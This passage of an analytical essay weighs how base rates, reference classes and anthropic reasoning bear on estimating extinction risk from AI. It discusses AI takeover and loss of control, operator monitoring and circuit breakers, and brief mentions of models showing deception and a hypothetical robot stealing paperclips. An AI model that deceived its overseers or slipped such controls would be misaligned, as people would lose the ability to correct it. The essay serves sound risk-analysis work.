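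The remark about countermeasures concerned human criminals, so it doesn't settle whether people could stop a system that none of them controlled. LeCun addressed that danger separately. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than humans, run them where they could switch them off, and improve them step by step. He also expected them not to build a system if they found they couldn't make it safe. As precedents, he cited nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, both of which people gave up as too dangerous.

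Orion is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because governments had agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so its engineers could not have continued legally, and no company stood to make a fortune from it. LeCun also told The Hub that chatbots such as ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that developers would replace the technology behind them within five years. That period ends in mid-2028, and the leading companies are still building on large language models.

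Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, made the opposite case a year later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, though he was not answering LeCun directly. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he contrasts existential risk with ordinary computer security. Someone whose account has been hacked gets a new password and moves on, but with an existential risk "you only get one chance". He grants that developers may do a good job with the next few generations of AI, but he expects them to fail eventually, because an attacker needs to find only one gap in everything a defender has to guard.

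Yampolskiy is right that nobody can learn from extinction, though this alone doesn't make extinction likely. He puts its probability above 99.99% because he supposes that, to prevent it, developers would have to write enormously complex software with no bugs for a hundred years. But most bugs in most programs kill nobody, and engineers keep imperfect aircraft safe with spare parts and backup systems.

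The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Crawford's draft. A reader recommended the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people become safer through trial and error. Someone, apparently Crawford, replied that he largely agreed but made an exception for existential risk, which he said calls for more careful planning beforehand.

Fridman raised the best argument for LeCun's side when he asked whether the gradual improvement of AI would give people a chance to learn. People can learn to prevent a catastrophe before it happens if smaller failures reveal the same faults first. Engineers, for example, could learn how a jet engine would fail in the air by testing it to destruction on the ground. LeCun and Yampolskiy therefore disagree largely about whether the failures of weaker AI systems resemble those of stronger ones closely enough for people to learn from them, and whether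 developers will stop to correct the faults they find.

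## How can a record with no extinctions yield a probability?

No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so no one who argues about AI has a past human extinction to study. That doesn't mean any estimate of the risk should start from zero, though people who doubt that AI could kill everyone sometimes argue that it should because the base rate of human extinction is zero.

The commuter's bus ran late on 10 of 50 mornings and never crashed. If a bus crashes once in 100,000 trips, almost everyone who records 50 trips will count no crashes, so a small risk would normally produce a count of zero. Any new kind of event also has a base rate of zero until it first happens. Nobody had died in the crash of a powered aeroplane until September 1908, when Thomas Selfridge was killed while flying as Orville Wright's passenger.

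A prior of exactly zero also makes learning impossible. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a number that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. A commuter who started with a prior of zero for bus crashes would still believe they never happen after being in one.

A record with no extinctions is strong evidence against a high probability of extinction per invention, but only weak evidence against a low one. If each new invention had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the probability of 100 harmless inventions in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. If the chance were 0.1%, the same run would happen about 90% of the time.

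### Three formulas for a count of zero

Statisticians have several ways to turn N past cases and no extinctions into a probability. The oldest is Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule. It first treats every chance of extinction per case, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, then updates on the N harmless cases. The mean of the resulting posterior distribution is 1/(N + 2), which is also the base rate after adding two imaginary cases to the record, one extinction and one harmless invention.

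The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0% or 100%. Using it is equivalent to adding half an extinction and half a harmless invention to the record, which gives a probability of 0.5/(N + 1).

The third formula gives an upper bound instead of a best guess. If each case independently has a chance p of causing extinction, the chance that none of N cases does is (1 − p)^N. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N. If p were any higher, a record with no extinctions would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring.

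| Past cases, no extinctions | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound (3/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

(For 10 cases the approximation is a little rough, and the exact bound is 26%.)

Laplace's estimates are about twice Jeffreys's for the same history, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Both formulas also give 50% when N is zero, which is a strange opening view of an invention nobody knows anything about. More generally, a person can start with a imaginary extinctions and b imaginary harmless cases, and the estimate after N real harmless cases is

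a / (a + b + N).

When no extinction has happened, history adds only to the denominator of this fraction. It can lower the estimate, but the person making the estimate has to supply the starting value.

Even people who start from the same probability can reach very different estimates after seeing the same history. Suppose an engineer and a historian both think that a new invention has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The engineer is as confident of that figure as if she had seen one extinction in 1,000 cases. The historian thinks that inventions are either nearly all harmless or nearly all deadly, and gives the deadly possibility one chance in 1,000, with the weight of a single imaginary case. After 100 harmless inventions, the engineer's estimate falls to 1/1,100, or 0.09%, and the historian's falls to 0.001/101, or 0.001%, which is about 90 times lower.

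### What counts as a case?

The choice of N can matter much more than the choice of prior. An optimist could count the more than 12 million American patents, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of extinction per patent at about 1 in 12 million. A pessimist could count only technologies that reorganized a whole society: farming, industry, and perhaps electricity and computing together as a third. With three cases, the same rule gives 20%. Both apply the rule correctly to accurate history, but their answers differ by a factor of more than two million.

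The patent figure looks reassuring partly because each patent is a small unit of history, but many more patents are still to come, and their risks add up. After N harmless cases, Laplace's prior gives about a 50% chance of at least one extinction in the next N, whether N counts patents, decades or industrial revolutions. Jeffreys's prior gives about 29%. Dividing history into smaller units therefore lowers the estimate for each unit, but not for a future that contains as much invention as the past.

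Hardly anyone believes that another round of human invention would carry a 50% or even a 29% chance of extinction, which is a good reason to distrust the priors behind these figures. But an optimist who rejects those priors has to supply a better one and justify it with something other than the absence of past extinctions, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. If 100 inventions turned out well for linked reasons, as vaccines and sewers did, they may provide only as much evidence as nine independent ones, which would raise Jeffreys's estimate from 0.5% to 5%.

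### Freitas-Groff's threatening inventions

Counting only inventions that might have looked dangerous leaves less freedom in choosing cases. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used such inventions as one of several reference classes for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He selected every invention on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for which he could construct a story about how it might cause something like extinction. Using Jeffreys's formula, he estimated the chance of extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention at between 0.61% and 6.33%.

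The range is wide because he counted in three ways. First he counted every threatening invention. Then he grouped those inventions into fairly distinct categories and counted the categories. Finally, he estimated how many past technologies he would have found threatening at the time, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that come with a plausible claim of extinction risk. Working his formula backwards gives the approximate number of cases in each count.

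| Way of counting | Approximate cases | Chance of extinction | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Distinct categories | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Based on today's emerging technologies | 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the choice of inventions is subjective and that the results depend heavily on the prior. People before the First World War seldom feared that an invention would end civilization, so a list of threatening inventions from earlier centuries mostly reflects what a modern reader can imagine. It is odd that the estimated risk from AI would fall if a reader lengthened the list by imagining more ways in which past inventions, such as the printing press, might have killed everyone.

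He thinks the estimates should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because they start from a 50% prior and ignore everything else, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. His point about the prior is fair. Humanity's long survival is weaker support, because people spent nearly all of that time without any of the inventions that seem most threatening, though it does suggest that humans are hard to wipe out by accident. In an online discussion of the report, also titled *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he writes that his own final probabilities are higher than its priors, so he evidently doesn't treat the history of inventions as decisive.

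The figures in the table cover only extinction. A permanent loss of control to AI would also be an existential catastrophe, even if people survived, but a count of extinctions would not include it.

### Why a thousand harmless inventions prove so little

All of these calculations treat the cases as alike, as if a bicycle and a hydrogen bomb were two draws from the same lottery. It is more realistic to suppose that there are two types of invention. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 past inventions could never have killed everyone, however badly people used them, and that 5 could have. Let q be the chance that an invention capable of killing everyone actually does so. The probability of the record we have, with no extinctions, is then

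1^995 × (1 − q)^5.

The 995 harmless inventions contribute a factor of 1 whatever q is, so they provide no evidence about q. Only the five capable inventions do, and five is a small sample. If q were 10%, all five would turn out safely 59% of the time, and if q were 30%, they would still do so 17% of the time. The 95% upper bound on q is 45%. Pooling all 1,000 inventions would have put the bound at 0.3%, 150 times lower.

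The harmless inventions do provide evidence of how rare capable inventions are, which matters to someone who doesn't know which type AI is. Let w be the probability that AI is the capable type, so the risk is w × q, and take Jeffreys's estimate of q from five cases, 8.3%. A person who knows only that AI is an invention could set w at 5 in 1,000, which gives a risk of 0.04%. A person who has looked at AI and thinks it as likely as not to be the capable type gets 4.2%. The long list of harmless inventions becomes much less useful once someone knows enough about AI to estimate w directly.

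Technology can have a good record on average and still carry a small risk of catastrophe. A company that sells earthquake insurance can make a profit every year for 50 years before an earthquake causes huge losses. Suppose that each major invention makes people 1% better off but also has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. If many worlds each developed 100 such inventions, 90% of them would still have people, who would be 2.7 times as well off as their ancestors. Historians in those worlds could truthfully report that every invention so far had improved life. After 1,000 inventions, only 37% of the original worlds would still have people.

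### Bostrom's urn

In a 2019 paper on what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from a giant urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on a forum for the progress movement, describes a white ball as a technology that greatly increases human welfare and a black ball as one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it." Humanity has drawn many white balls and some of mixed shades, but so far no black one.

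The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they first change how they govern themselves. The change Bostrom has in mind is mainly much stronger powers to stop individuals and states from doing harm. He counts the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output, as devastation, so a black ball need not cause extinction. In one of his thought experiments, physicists discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a few simple materials. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare and expensive materials, but it was only luck that physics made them so hard to build. Crutzen's remark about bromine and the ozone layer describes the same kind of luck.

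How much a run of white balls should reassure people depends on what they know about the urn. Suppose they know it holds 1,000 balls, exactly one of them black, and they draw at random without putting any back. Each white ball they draw raises the chance that the next is black, so the danger grows as the safe record gets longer. The first draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black. After 900 white balls, the black one is among the last 100, so the next draw has a 1 in 100 chance.

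Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the urn contains a black ball. After 900 white draws, the probability that a black ball remains in the urn falls to about 9%, which an optimist could cite. But a pessimist could cite the chance that the next ball is black, which rises slightly, from 0.05% to 0.09%, because any black ball must be among the few that remain.

Real inventors don't draw at random either. They tend to reach the easier inventions first, and the later ones often give people more power over nature and each other. If black balls lie mostly near the bottom, white balls from the top are poor evidence about them. An optimist could reply that people also draw better defences as they go, so a ball's colour may depend on what they have already drawn. A new virus, for example, is less dangerous in a world that can design a vaccine in days. Bostrom's picture doesn't show this well, because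 it makes each ball's colour seem fixed.

Engler and Fischer (2024) try to quantify the risk in *Drawing blanks and winning*, arguing that somebody needs to assess it if Bostrom's hypothesis is right. Nobody knows how many black balls are in the urn, and no draw so far has produced one, so any estimate has to rely on an assumption about the urn instead of data.

### Do survivors underestimate past danger?

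A clean record is also suspect because only survivors can examine it. Observation selection distorts evidence when the existence of the person examining it depends on what happened. Nobody could ever find a human extinction in humanity's past, however likely extinction had been.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that survivors underestimate the frequency of the worst disasters. Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Among 1,000 such planets, everyone lives on the 500 without an eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 with one. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

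The factor grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. If an eruption killed everyone every time, no one alive on any planet would find one in the record. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to end humanity. They wrote mainly about asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, but if they are right, the conclusion seems to apply to inventions too. The formulas for a count of zero would then be useless for any invention that was certain to kill everyone if it went wrong, leaving only the prior.

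Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, checked how large this distortion could be for natural dangers. They began with a simple model in which humans face a constant extinction rate of μ a year, so their chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be one in a million if the yearly chance of extinction were about 1 in 14,000, and one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. The true yearly chance is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Based on the 2 million years for which the genus *Homo* has existed, it is probably below 1 in 870,000. These three bounds correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century.

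Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then allowed for the fact that a species needs time to develop science before anyone can do this calculation. They tried four models of how science develops. In the simplest, it develops by chance at a steady rate, and the correction never raised the bounds by more than a factor of two. If extinction were very common, the few species that developed science would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, and they would look back on a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against a very high extinction rate. It would be worthless as evidence only if science could never develop early, for example if it always took 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

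### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) and argues that no correction is needed. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

His argument, applied to the volcano, is that survivors should take the frequency of eruptions they observe more or less at face value. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They might use Ćirković and colleagues' figures to multiply this frequency by 5.5 and conclude that the true chance is 50%. But consider 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% per period, and 100,000 calm ones, where it is 1 in 11. On a dangerous planet, 11 periods usually bring several eruptions, and hardly anyone survives them all. About 54 dangerous planets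 end up with survivors and exactly one eruption, compared with about 3,855 calm planets. People with that record should therefore think they are probably on a calm planet, where the true chance matches the frequency they observed.

Thomas agrees that, for any given true rate, survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than that rate suggests. But he thinks others have neglected that survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. The arithmetic shows that the two effects cancel. Both kinds of planet had one eruption to survive and the same 10% chance of surviving it, so the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect the comparison.

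Counting planets in this way assumes that the inhabitants can treat themselves as a random pick from all the survivors, which some philosophers dispute. Thomas avoids the assumption by imagining an observer on Mars, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill can use Earth's geological record to estimate the rate of eruptions, just as she could estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses. Jack, on Earth, has the same record and knows the same facts, except that he also knows he is Jack. It is hard to see how he could learn anything about volcanoes from that, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

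Survivorship can still mislead people who choose their cases after the event. In another of Thomas's examples, someone finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. That proves nothing about the diet, since anyone who had died would not have been in the group. It would be impressive evidence if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100. Newspaper clippings of foolish fears resemble the first group, so the survivorship objection applies to them even if Thomas is right.

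Thomas applies the same reasoning to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who take it as given that humans lived long enough to develop science, even though this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes that evidence, he finds that their original bounds need no adjustment, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. In practice they nearly agree, because Snyder-Beattie's group had already found the correction to be small. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also concludes that the naive estimate is "probably ok after all", though its author worries about disagreeing with so many clever people.

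Thomas seems to have the better argument, though he acknowledges that it depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which philosophers still dispute. If he is right, optimists may count the absence of past extinctions as ordinary evidence, but a short record is weak evidence. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. Taken at face value, those 77 years without an extinction rule out only annual extinction risks above about 3.9%, at 95% confidence.

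Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence about the risk from asteroids, but they don't justify optimism about AI, which didn't exist for nearly all of that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and that they offer no similar guarantee for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI.

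### Smaller disasters

Because human extinction has never happened, some researchers estimate its probability by extrapolating from smaller disasters. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt lists events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that kill 10% are about ten times rarer, at 0.2% a year. In an earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt describes the pattern behind these figures, which is that a disaster's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it kills.

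There is little reason to think the pattern extends to disasters that kill everyone. If it did, they would happen at a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. The worst event in Steinhardt's list, the Black Death, killed about 27% of humanity, and killing the last people on remote islands is much harder than killing the first in crowded cities. A yearly risk of 0.02% is 1 in 5,000, well above the 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat as a near-certain upper limit for natural causes. At least for natural disasters, the rate must fall below the pattern somewhere between 27% and 100% of humanity killed.

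Steinhardt's list offers optimists some support, because every event on it was a war, a famine or an epidemic. He argues that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so being new can't by itself raise a technology's risk far above the base rate. Technology didn't directly cause the events on the list, but classifying them as wars, famines and epidemics obscures some of its contribution. The smallpox that killed millions in Mexico in 1520 had crossed the Atlantic by ship, and the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity, was fought with bombers and tanks. The deadliest war on the list by share of population, an 8th-century rebellion in China, was fought without either. Cigarettes killed more people in the 20th century than the Second World War did, but too slowly to be included on the list.

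### Nuclear near misses

Near misses are another way to learn from something that hasn't happened. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

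A plain count records no nuclear war in either year. To learn more, one can split the risk into steps:

chance of extinction = chance of a crisis × chance that it leads to war × chance that the war kills everyone.

Past crises give some evidence about the first step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a version of this calculation. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If the odds were one in three, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most conservative upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes combined. But the 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were one man's judgment, which nobody can check because the crisis happened only once.

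The second step is harder to estimate than stories about Arkhipov and Petrov suggest. Suppose there have been ten comparable crises and no war. Some people will see ten narrow escapes, while others will see safeguards that worked every time. Jeffreys's formula puts the chance of war per crisis at 4.5%, and the exact 95% upper bound is 26%, so the record is consistent with either a fairly robust system or a fragile one. Even Jeffreys's formula gives a hardly comforting 29% or so chance of war over ten more such crises.

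The details of each case help to decide between these readings. An escape was largely luck if one person's decision was the last barrier, and less so if other barriers remained. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and ground radar would soon have shown no missiles. The submarine seems to have come closer to disaster, because it had lost contact with Moscow and the men on board had to decide for themselves. The list of known cases is also incomplete, because governments keep some incidents secret and historians tend to write about the dramatic ones.

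A count of past inventions like Freitas-Groff's leaves out near misses. It treats nuclear weapons as at most a few harmless cases, just like a technology that never came close to disaster. Suppose the chance of a large nuclear war since 1949 was 30%, and such a war had a 1% chance of killing everyone. The count would still record a success, even though people had taken a 30% risk of losing hundreds of millions of lives. The implied chance of extinction, however, would be only 0.3%. Near misses are therefore good evidence that people have sometimes managed dangerous technology badly and been lucky, but much weaker evidence that extinction was ever likely.

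## Does advanced AI belong with earlier technologies?

Any estimate of AI risk based on a record of harmless inventions assumes that AI belongs with those inventions. Someone who compared AI with newly arrived species would start from a record that contains many extinctions. Both records describe real events, but they can lead to estimates that differ more than a thousandfold.

### The reference class problem

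The 19th-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people who moved to Madeira became less healthy, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who moved there became healthier. An Englishman with tuberculosis should stay at home based on the first figure, but move to Madeira based on the second.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and an outcome that is common in one may be rare in another. The frequencies don't show which class to use. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem affects nearly every account of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. He concludes that a probability is always relative to some description of the case. If so, "the probability that AI kills everyone" is incomplete until the speaker explains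 what they are assuming about AI.

An obvious remedy is to use the narrowest class available, but narrower classes have fewer members. A doctor could look up what happened to English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, while the narrowest class for superhuman AI has no past members. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem is easier for people who make many predictions at once. An insurer, for example, can check its forecasts separately for smokers, drivers and the elderly, and correct them wherever they fail. The paper grants that statistics alone can't solve the problem for an individual case, and the arrival of superhuman AI is an individual case.

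Reference classes can still be useful. Freitas-Groff cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, who held that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand. The best forecasters also tend to start from a base rate and then adjust it. But researchers learned this from questions whose answers they could later check, and many of those questions, such as how long a building project will take, have a fairly obvious reference class.

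### Cowen and Alexander

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a different lesson from history in a 2023 blog post, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Cowen pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He thought people who speculate about such a future talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything might end than how it might hold together. He considered existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imagined future. People were right to go ahead with fire and printing, he wrote, so "we should take the plunge."

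Alexander calls the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want wouldn't show that the chance of an attack was 1%, because the items on such a list aren't equally likely.

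Alexander suggests that Cowen may mean that the base rate for inventions killing everyone is about zero, and that uncertain arguments aren't enough to move anyone far from it. Alexander answers with another base rate. He writes that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and wiped it out each time, which would put the base rate near 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander agrees with them that it can't be won and is best avoided.

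Alexander's count is poor history. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for around half a million years, and a species that gradually evolves into another leaves living descendants. But the count still serves his purpose, which was to show how easily anyone can find a reference class that supports the conclusion they want.

Cowen is right to be wary of elaborate stories of doom. However, if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee that they will be good, and he chose fire and printing as examples knowing how they turned out. Alexander is also wrong to say that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50% chance, since no two can be true together. His 33% estimate for extinction doesn't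 depend on this rule, because it comes from thinking about AI.

### Freitas-Groff's other classes

Freitas-Groff played both sides of the tennis match on purpose. Besides past inventions, he worked out how often catastrophe occurs in several other classes that superhuman AI might belong to. These are his estimates for the 50 years after it arrives:

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
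|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction from asteroids, supernovae, bioterrorism and the like | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

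The average for more capable species is about 1,200 times the average for known extinction threats. Some rows also measure something other than human extinction. The product figures, for example, cover defects such as faulty car brakes, and Freitas-Groff gives them little weight. He gives the most weight to the species class, followed by the known threats.

Even within the species class, the answer depends on what one counts. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans reached them. For genera (groups of related species), the share is 67%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average per great ape species is about 6%. The average over all 450 or so primate species is 0.1%. Which of these figures applies to superhuman AI depends on whether it would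 be more like a human or more like a typical monkey.

A base rate from animals can't settle whether advanced AI belongs with earlier technologies. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Greater intelligence seems to have given one species power over the others only after it passed some threshold, perhaps the point at which people could accumulate knowledge through language. Freitas-Groff also assumes that AI would act faster than people do and converts 50 years of AI activity into a longer period of human activity, so his base rate from animals already includes a judgment about AI.

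The result also depends on the method of averaging. Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted average is 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric average of 0.03%, and neither method is plainly wrong. An ordinary average depends mostly on the largest figures. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric average is about 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He thinks this justifies concern without speculative arguments, though most of the classes don't support odds of doom above 50%. The range is useful mainly for showing which comparison a high or low figure relies on. The true risk could lie outside it, because it covers only the classes he thought of.

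His estimates of how much AI would control are higher, at 5% to 60% of the resources people now have. They draw on different comparisons, including the share of wealth that governments and companies hold. But a share of resources is not a probability of catastrophe, since companies can own a great deal while people still govern them.

### Is "technology" too broad a class?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects that technology is too varied to serve as a reference class. Ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors are all technology, but they have too little in common to help anyone predict whether the next technology will do good. Elmore calls grouping them together a "bucket error", which means treating separate things as if they were one.

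Elmore adds that people who think technology is always bad make the same mistake. Optimists tend to leave nuclear and chemical weapons off their lists of inventions, although governments have restricted both without holding back progress. Elmore thinks it would be just as accurate to class advanced AI as a weapon or an alien mind.

One critic agreed with most of this but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb, comparable to "lying is bad". Such a rule is usually right and helps when the consequences are unclear, and people can drop it when they have strong evidence against it. The critic also thought that many people are biased against new technology and that this bias probably affects how they see AI. The defence is reasonable, because someone who knows only that a new invention is coming should expect it to do more good than harm. Elmore therefore goes too far if the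 claim is that the broad class contains no information. But because the rule allows exceptions, it can't by itself show that the evidence about AI is too weak to justify one.

Another critic argued that people have to use the broad class until advanced AI exists, because more cases improve the estimate. The critic compared AI to a bone marrow transplant that kills two-thirds of patients when everyone who goes without it will die. A patient who can't know in advance whether they will survive should still accept it. More cases do make an estimate more precise, but they help only if they are relevant. In the transplant example, the doctor uses the death rate for that operation and that disease. It would be reckless to use the average for all medical treatment, which includes aspirin and eye tests.

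Others who replied accepted that AI will probably turn out very well but still thought a 10% chance of catastrophe was far too high. Königs's definition of optimism allows for this, since a gamble can be a bad one even when a good result is likely.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for continuity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They avoid much of Elmore's objection by comparing AI with a narrower class, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it should not be thought of as a separate species. They are not predicting that AI will matter little, since they also call electricity and the internet normal, and both transformed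 the economy.

They first argue that researchers may find a better method suddenly, but its effects take time because companies have to build products with it and organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Development is also slow where errors can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not safely let them learn on the road at that rate.

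Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that danger comes from the power people give an AI system, more than from its capabilities. Operators can limit a system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, and fit circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Businesses have a reason to do this because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has outlasted more aggressive rivals such as Cruise, which lost its licence. Where this incentive is too weak, regulators can step in, as they did when American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that social media has gone worse, because its harms are hard to trace to particular products and regulators have been slow to act.

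In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that an AI has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider this an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

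By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until further measurements ruled that out. But the asteroid's path was already fixed when astronomers made their estimate. The risk from AI depends partly on what developers and governments will do, which makes it more like the risk of nuclear war, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also argues. Astronomers also treated the asteroid's risk as a good reason to keep looking while it was still speculative.

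Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI and describe what they take to be the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A median outcome can be mild even if disaster is fairly likely. For example, if there were a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance that AI would turn out like electricity, the median outcome would still be the one like electricity.

They also deny that AI risk has any useful reference class. They had already argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these probabilities amount to speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". This is compatible with their repeated comparisons of AI with electricity if electricity is a guide only to how fast AI will spread and how institutions will respond. In that case, electricity's good record can't also be evidence that an AI takeover is improbable.

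By late 2026 their position had shifted somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think how fast society changes will depend mostly on people and organizations. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone reforms them. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When leading AI agents produced research papers, expert reviewers rejected them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is sensible because the failures of today's agents are weak evidence about the agents of 2028.

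### Does slow adoption make AI safe?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, published a reply in 2025 titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI systems that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but many doctors simply began asking ChatGPT about their patients. AI companies can use each new model in their own research at once, without waiting for anyone else. The group also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars took may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, and future AI may learn faster.

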